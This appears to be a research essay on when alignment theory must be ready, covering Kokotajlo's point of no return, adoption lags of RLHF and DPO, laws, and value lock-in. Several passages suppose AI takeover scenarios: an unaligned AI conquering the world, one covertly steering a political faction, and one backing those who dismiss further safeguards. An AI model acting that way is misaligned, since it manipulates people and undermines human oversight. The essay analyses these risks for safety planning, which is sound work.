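A good test would be more useful than either. One of Nesov's readers thought that if AI assistance is coming soon, the most important things to prepare are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it can eventually work. With a reliable test, people could let AI try thousands of definitions, including ones no theorist would have thought of, without needing to trust the AI's motives much.

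Theorists don't have such a test, and producing one may be as hard as solving the problem. A proof can test Garrabrant's formula, but a test for his underlying question would have to determine whether a mathematical space captures what matters about real agents. The closest substitute is a list of cases that any answer must handle, and nobody can be sure such a list is complete.

Africa expects this to remain a bottleneck. In March 2026, three of the five research agendas Africa considered still lacked the right precise questions. AI could suggest 20 ways to make a vague concern precise, but a person would have to judge which one captured it. Africa guessed that AI would speed up such work about twofold, with no large change within 18 months. In the same note, Africa expected AI to be slower at mathematics than at engineering, which looks too cautious after the proofs of autumn 2026. Anthropic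 (2026) highlighted a similar point from First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics. First Proof's creators wrote that most research consists of working out what the question is.

For now, the most useful thing a theorist can leave is probably a precise problem, along with the reason for asking it and the cases where earlier answers failed. People can test this before crunch time. They could give one copy of a model only Garrabrant's formula, a second copy the formula and his reasons, and a third the failed attempts as well. If only the third produced an alternative that decision theorists could use, theorists would have good reason to start writing down their failed attempts.

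## Alignment choices that are fixed before transformative AI arrives

If the leading companies decide how to train and oversee their most important systems before transformative AI arrives, the deadline for useful alignment theory also falls before arrival. A company that has already decided may ignore a theorem that would have changed its plans a year earlier. Fast AI can't make up for a missed deadline, even if theorists have carefully prepared the problem for it to solve.

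### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people who plan careers around AI timelines should focus on the point of no return, when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to do much about it. People making these plans usually ask when AI will take over or transform the economy, but the point of no return might come years before AI controls anything. His three examples of such a point have quite different consequences for alignment theory.

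Suppose a company has built a superhuman AI agent and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release unaligned AI with no aligned AI to oppose it. The released AI may take years to conquer the world, but people won't be able to stop it after its release. A theory of alignment could prevent this if it were ready beforehand, but not if it needed two more years. A negative result might also help, since a proof that the usual kind of AI can't accept correction could persuade the other developers faster than warnings do. But if transformative AI means AI that can do most research work, an agent like this probably comes later, so the example doesn't show that the deadline for alignment theory falls before transformative AI arrives.

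The second example does allow an early deadline. In it, weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy, begin to drive a slow takeoff, and make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow progress or keep AI out of positions of power. This would hurt policy work more than alignment theory. A company that refuses to slow down may still accept a better training method if it costs little, though it would probably reject a theory that required years of delay.

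In the last example, AI is good at persuasion and not much else. Public debate becomes so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects take the risk seriously, or the people working on AI risk get worse at finding the truth. Theorists could keep proving theorems, but they might have no audience. A computer-checked proof would be hard to argue away, but definitions depend on people's judgment, which the persuasion tools would have damaged. This could happen long before AI can do research, so theorists would get no AI help beforehand.

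A few months later, Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, gave reasons to expect the point of no return before AI speeds up economic growth. Faster global growth requires AI cheap enough to replace many workers, and then new products and factories. But a single very smart AI might be able to control a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An unaligned AI might not even need to do that. If a faulty safety method had produced it, it could support the respected people who already said the method worked and that anyone asking for more safeguards was paranoid.

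Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth accelerated only around 1850. He warned against relying heavily on such analogies, and thought the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. His argument is a good reason not to infer alignment theory's deadline from an economic forecast. It gives less reason to expect the deadline before AI can help with theory, because an AI that can run a political faction from behind the scenes can probably also do research.

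### Different deadlines for different kinds of work

LessWrong's annual review of posts produced the most useful criticism. One reviewer accepted the practical point of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* but objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a kind of intervention. If someone drops a ball, when does it become too late to stop it from hitting the ground? That depends on the net. A ball of mass $m$ has momentum $mgt$ after falling for $t$ seconds, where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. If a net can stop a momentum of at most $p$, it becomes useless after

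$$t = \frac{p}{mg}$$

seconds. For a ball of one kilogram, a net that can stop 19.6 units of momentum is useless after two seconds, and one twice as strong is useful for four. It would make no sense to look up the ball's point of no return first and then decide how strong a net to buy.

The reviewer also doubted that influence disappears on any identifiable date, and argued that anyone pessimistic about alignment should think people have already lost most of their chances. Some were lost when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on the problem.

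Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with nearly all of this. He had defined the point of no return relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence, and had written that influence might fade over several years. But he measured the loss against the influence people have now, so most of the loss can't already have happened. He offered to call the single date a toy model if the post went further in the review, though he thought most readers already knew that influence, and therefore the point of no return, is part of people's model of the world and not an objective fact about it.

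The criticism matters more for choosing between kinds of work than his reply suggests, because theory, engineering and policy can have different deadlines. An engineer may still be able to make a small improvement to the last stage of training a few weeks before release. A campaign for a law may be too late once companies have organised against it. In the comments on his post, Kokotajlo said that AI risk might eventually need a public campaign, but that starting a political movement could easily do more harm than good. If quiet persuasion works only while there is little organised opposition, its deadline may be the earliest of all, even though it needs no research.

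Another commenter noted that people know little now about how to use their influence, and that it will shrink as they learn more. Theory work in the last months before a deadline is therefore valuable if AI is good at research by then, and early work is valuable when a result needs years to reach a real system.

### Training methods that are costly to replace

Alignment theory has an early deadline only if something fixes developers' choices before transformative AI arrives, and the most obvious candidate is the difficulty of changing technology. After Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design, in 2017, nearly every leading language model came to use it, and companies built their software and expertise around it. Suppose a theorist showed that an AI can reliably accept correction only if its goals are listed separately from its knowledge. A trained neural network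 has no such list, so developers would have to start again with a different kind of AI and catch up with years of progress. A company whose rivals are a month behind is very unlikely to do that alone.

Developers have changed their alignment methods much more easily, because they apply most of them late in training. OpenAI made InstructGPT, its first language models trained to follow instructions, by further training the existing GPT-3, and made them the default for its customers in January 2022. By that December, Anthropic had published constitutional AI, in which an AI judges answers against written principles, replacing some of the human feedback.

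The deadline for a theoretical result depends on how much of the existing system it would replace. Theory that improves the feedback a model gets can arrive late. Agent foundations may have less time if it leads to a more mathematical kind of AI, as its supporters in Plan A hope. The choice to build AI out of large neural networks, which would block that kind of AI, was made more than a decade ago. Only a long slowdown, or AI that can rebuild the technology quickly, would reopen that choice.

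### Company plans and laws

A company can also commit itself to a plan by promising regulators and customers that it will oversee its models in a certain way. Switching to another method then means new tests and awkward explanations, even when the new method is better.

So far companies have kept revising what they want from their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. The company also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A theorist with a better account of what it means to follow someone's intent would therefore still have been in time that autumn. But a company can rewrite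 a document without changing how it trains AI to follow it. OpenAI said it was exploring training methods to teach models the reasons for its principles, which suggests that it hadn't settled the method either.

Laws can take years to pass. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, because the original proposal came before ChatGPT. If a law required a particular safety test, companies might have to keep using it for years after theorists found a flaw in it.

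But legislators can plan for revision. The AI Act lets the Commission change, without a new law, the amount of training computation above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Some rules also disappear quickly. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI less than fifteen months after it was signed. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't tell them which alignment method to use, which leaves room for later theory. The danger is greater for future laws with more specific requirements.

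### Decisions already handed to AI

People could also lose the chance to change course because they have come to depend on AI. One LessWrong writer distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI can stop people from turning it off, from a soft one, when people no longer want to turn it off. OpenAI faced a minor version of the soft one in August 2025. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users missed it. Their attachment only delayed the removal, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A commenter pointed out that the will to turn AI off can disappear and later return, so "no return" may be too strong.

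People disagree about how fast society will hand important decisions to AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect high-consequence tasks to change slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and regulation is strict. In reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites Grok, the AI built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts. The episode shows that users will keep relying on an AI after a serious failure. It is weaker evidence about hospitals or armies, because asking a chatbot whether a news story is true is not the kind of task that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to change slowly.

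Delegating research to AI is most worrying inside AI companies, because it can settle alignment choices. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents already chose the training methods, though people set the goals and decided which results to trust. If an AI also chose how to align its successor, and nobody understood the method well enough to object, theorists outside the process would have little influence over that choice.

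In 2026, the American government had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off, and Amodei delayed a training run. Both cases are evidence that governments and AI companies could still intervene at that point, but neither shows what people would do about an AI that a whole economy relied on.

### How long a result takes to reach a model

Even if every choice stays open until a system's design is final, a theoretical result has to be ready earlier. Somebody must turn it into a technique, test it and get a company to use it in a training run. If developers fix the design at time $F$ and adoption takes $L$ years, the deadline for theory is

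$$D = F - L$$

Learning from human preferences is a well-documented example. In June 2017, Christiano, Amodei and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on tasks that are hard to express as a formula. A person repeatedly picked the better of two short video clips. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the AI's score. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

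| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Method works on simulated robots and Atari games | |
| September 2019 | OpenAI applies it to a language model, GPT-2 | 27 |
| September 2020 | OpenAI uses it to train models that write good summaries | 12 |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the standard model for OpenAI's customers | 16 |

The whole process took four years and seven months, and the InstructGPT paper followed in March 2022. If developers fixed the design of the decisive systems at the end of 2030, a result with the same lag would have to be ready by the end of May 2026.

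This case may be too optimistic a precedent for alignment theory. The 2017 paper already contained a working technique, several of its inventors worked at the company that later adopted it, and customers clearly liked the result. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Debate between AIs began as a more theoretical proposal in 2018, and Bowkis and colleagues were still discussing obstacles to it in 2026.

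Differential privacy is closer to what agent foundations researchers hope to produce. It comes from outside AI safety and mathematically defines what it means for statistics to reveal little about any one person. Computer scientists published the definition in 2006, Google began using it in Chrome in 2014, and the United States first applied it to a census in 2020. If a good definition in alignment also took eight years to reach a widely used product, that would be longer than the entire period before superintelligence in many forecasts.

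There are also reasons to think 55 months is too long. Nobody was in a hurry in 2017, and part of the delay was a wait for language models that were good enough to be worth training this way. Once developers had a working process, they adopted a mathematical improvement to it much faster. In May 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization, which removes the need for a separate network to predict people's choices. They started from the usual aim of giving a model a high score while keeping it close to the original model, and showed that the best model $\pi$ for any score $r$ satisfies

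$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\beta$ sets how close the model must stay to $\pi_0$. The last term depends only on the question, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same question. Developers can therefore adjust the model's own probabilities to match people's choices. Meta used the method in Llama 3 within eleven months. It spread quickly because it lowered the cost of a job developers were already doing, whereas a new theory of shutdown might make their job harder.

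#### Whether AI shortens the lag

AI probably shortens some of these steps a great deal. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study went from choosing a method to testing it on a small model in hours. If AI had sped up the first two steps in the table tenfold and left the last unchanged, the total would have fallen from 55 months to about 20. If AI had also halved the time for the last step, the total would have been about 12 months.

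The remaining time would mostly go to large training runs and to people deciding whether to trust the method. For theory, someone must first work out what a theorem about ideal agents implies for a neural network, and no date in the table covers that step. AI has so far helped least with this kind of conceptual work. Theorists could do some of it in advance by stating, along with each problem, what a developer should change if the answer is yes.

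An alignment result that just misses one training run can't be used until the next. If a new model is trained every few months, the delay does little harm until the run that produces transformative AI, and nobody can be sure beforehand which run that will be.

### Locked-in values and locked-in power

Much of the writing on lock-in is about the long-term survival of values and institutions, a broader subject than alignment methods. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. Past institutions lost control through foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, social and technological change, and rebellion. An institution run by AI could store exact copies of its goals, replace its officials with identical ones and rely on guards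 that never changed sides. If it also dominated the world, no foreign power could interfere.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his case for the importance of this century. His treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and was backed only by informal notes by Jess Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. Riedel later helped fill that gap by writing the 2022 report with Finnveden and Carl Shulman. Its main claim is that AGI would make lock-in possible, which is easier to defend than a prediction that anyone will bring it about.

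Locking in values also depends on keeping an AI's goals stable. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans seem to store their values in many scattered habits and intuitions. If AI does the same, new experiences might change its goals. An institution could compare its AIs with older copies and reset any that had drifted, but it would first have to recognise the drift. A better theory of agents would help it do so, so progress in alignment theory could make it easier for a bad government to keep its values in place permanently.

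Preserving values permanently requires AGI, so this kind of lock-in can't impose a deadline before AGI exists. People who cite it as a reason to expect alignment theory to run out of time before AGI arrives are confusing it with companies settling on a poor alignment method, which could happen years earlier.

The philosopher William MacAskill nevertheless sees reasons to act before then. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society's values to molten glass, which people can shape only while it is hot. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse accept that people could leave many problems to aligned superintelligence, but argue that other problems need earlier preparation because the chance to influence them closes sooner. The distribution of power is one example. A small group that controlled the first very capable AI might seize a government, and a superintelligence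 that arrived later might obey that group.

Political lock-in would not necessarily end the need for alignment theory. Rulers who had seized power with AI's help would still want their next AI to obey them, and might use a good theorem about making AI accept correction. The theorem would still reduce the risk that AI escapes human control, but it would do nothing for the people who had lost political power. So the deadline for alignment theory can fall after the deadline for keeping power widely shared, and people who care about both need to work on keeping power shared first.

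### What an early deadline does to the alternatives

Early lock-in of alignment methods strengthens the short-timelines argument against slow theory, but not necessarily the case for switching to other work, because most alternatives help only after a company or a parliament acts on them. The table compares how long three kinds of work take, using invented figures.

| Work | Research | Adoption | Choices fixed in 8 years | In 5 years | In 3 years | In 18 months |
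|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 5 years | 2 years | in time | late | late | late |
| A new law | 1 year | 3 years | in time | in time | late | late |
| A new training method | 1 year | 1 year | in time | in time | in time | late |

Moving the lock-in from eight years to five weakens the case only for theory, and a funder would have good reason to move money towards laws or experiments. Moving it from five years to three weakens the case for laws, so a funder who responded by putting even more into legislation would be making a mistake. At 18 months, all three are late, and the best remaining choices are those that people can use almost at once, such as an existing test or a company's promise to delay a release.

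Some theoretical work can also be useful quickly. A counterexample like the helper program needs no training run, because it only has to convince the people who were about to rely on a bad definition. They might change their plans within a week of reading it, whereas a complete theory of shutdown would still need years of development. If companies are about to settle on a method, looking for its flaws is probably a better use of a theorist's time than starting on its replacement.

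Work that keeps choices open helps in every case in the table. A company could design its training process so that it can replace the alignment method without starting again, and legislators could require a yearly review of each safety test. Either measure would move the deadline later without delaying AI. Theorists have an unusually strong interest in such measures because their work takes longest, but they would have to persuade engineers and legislators to adopt them before the choices are fixed.
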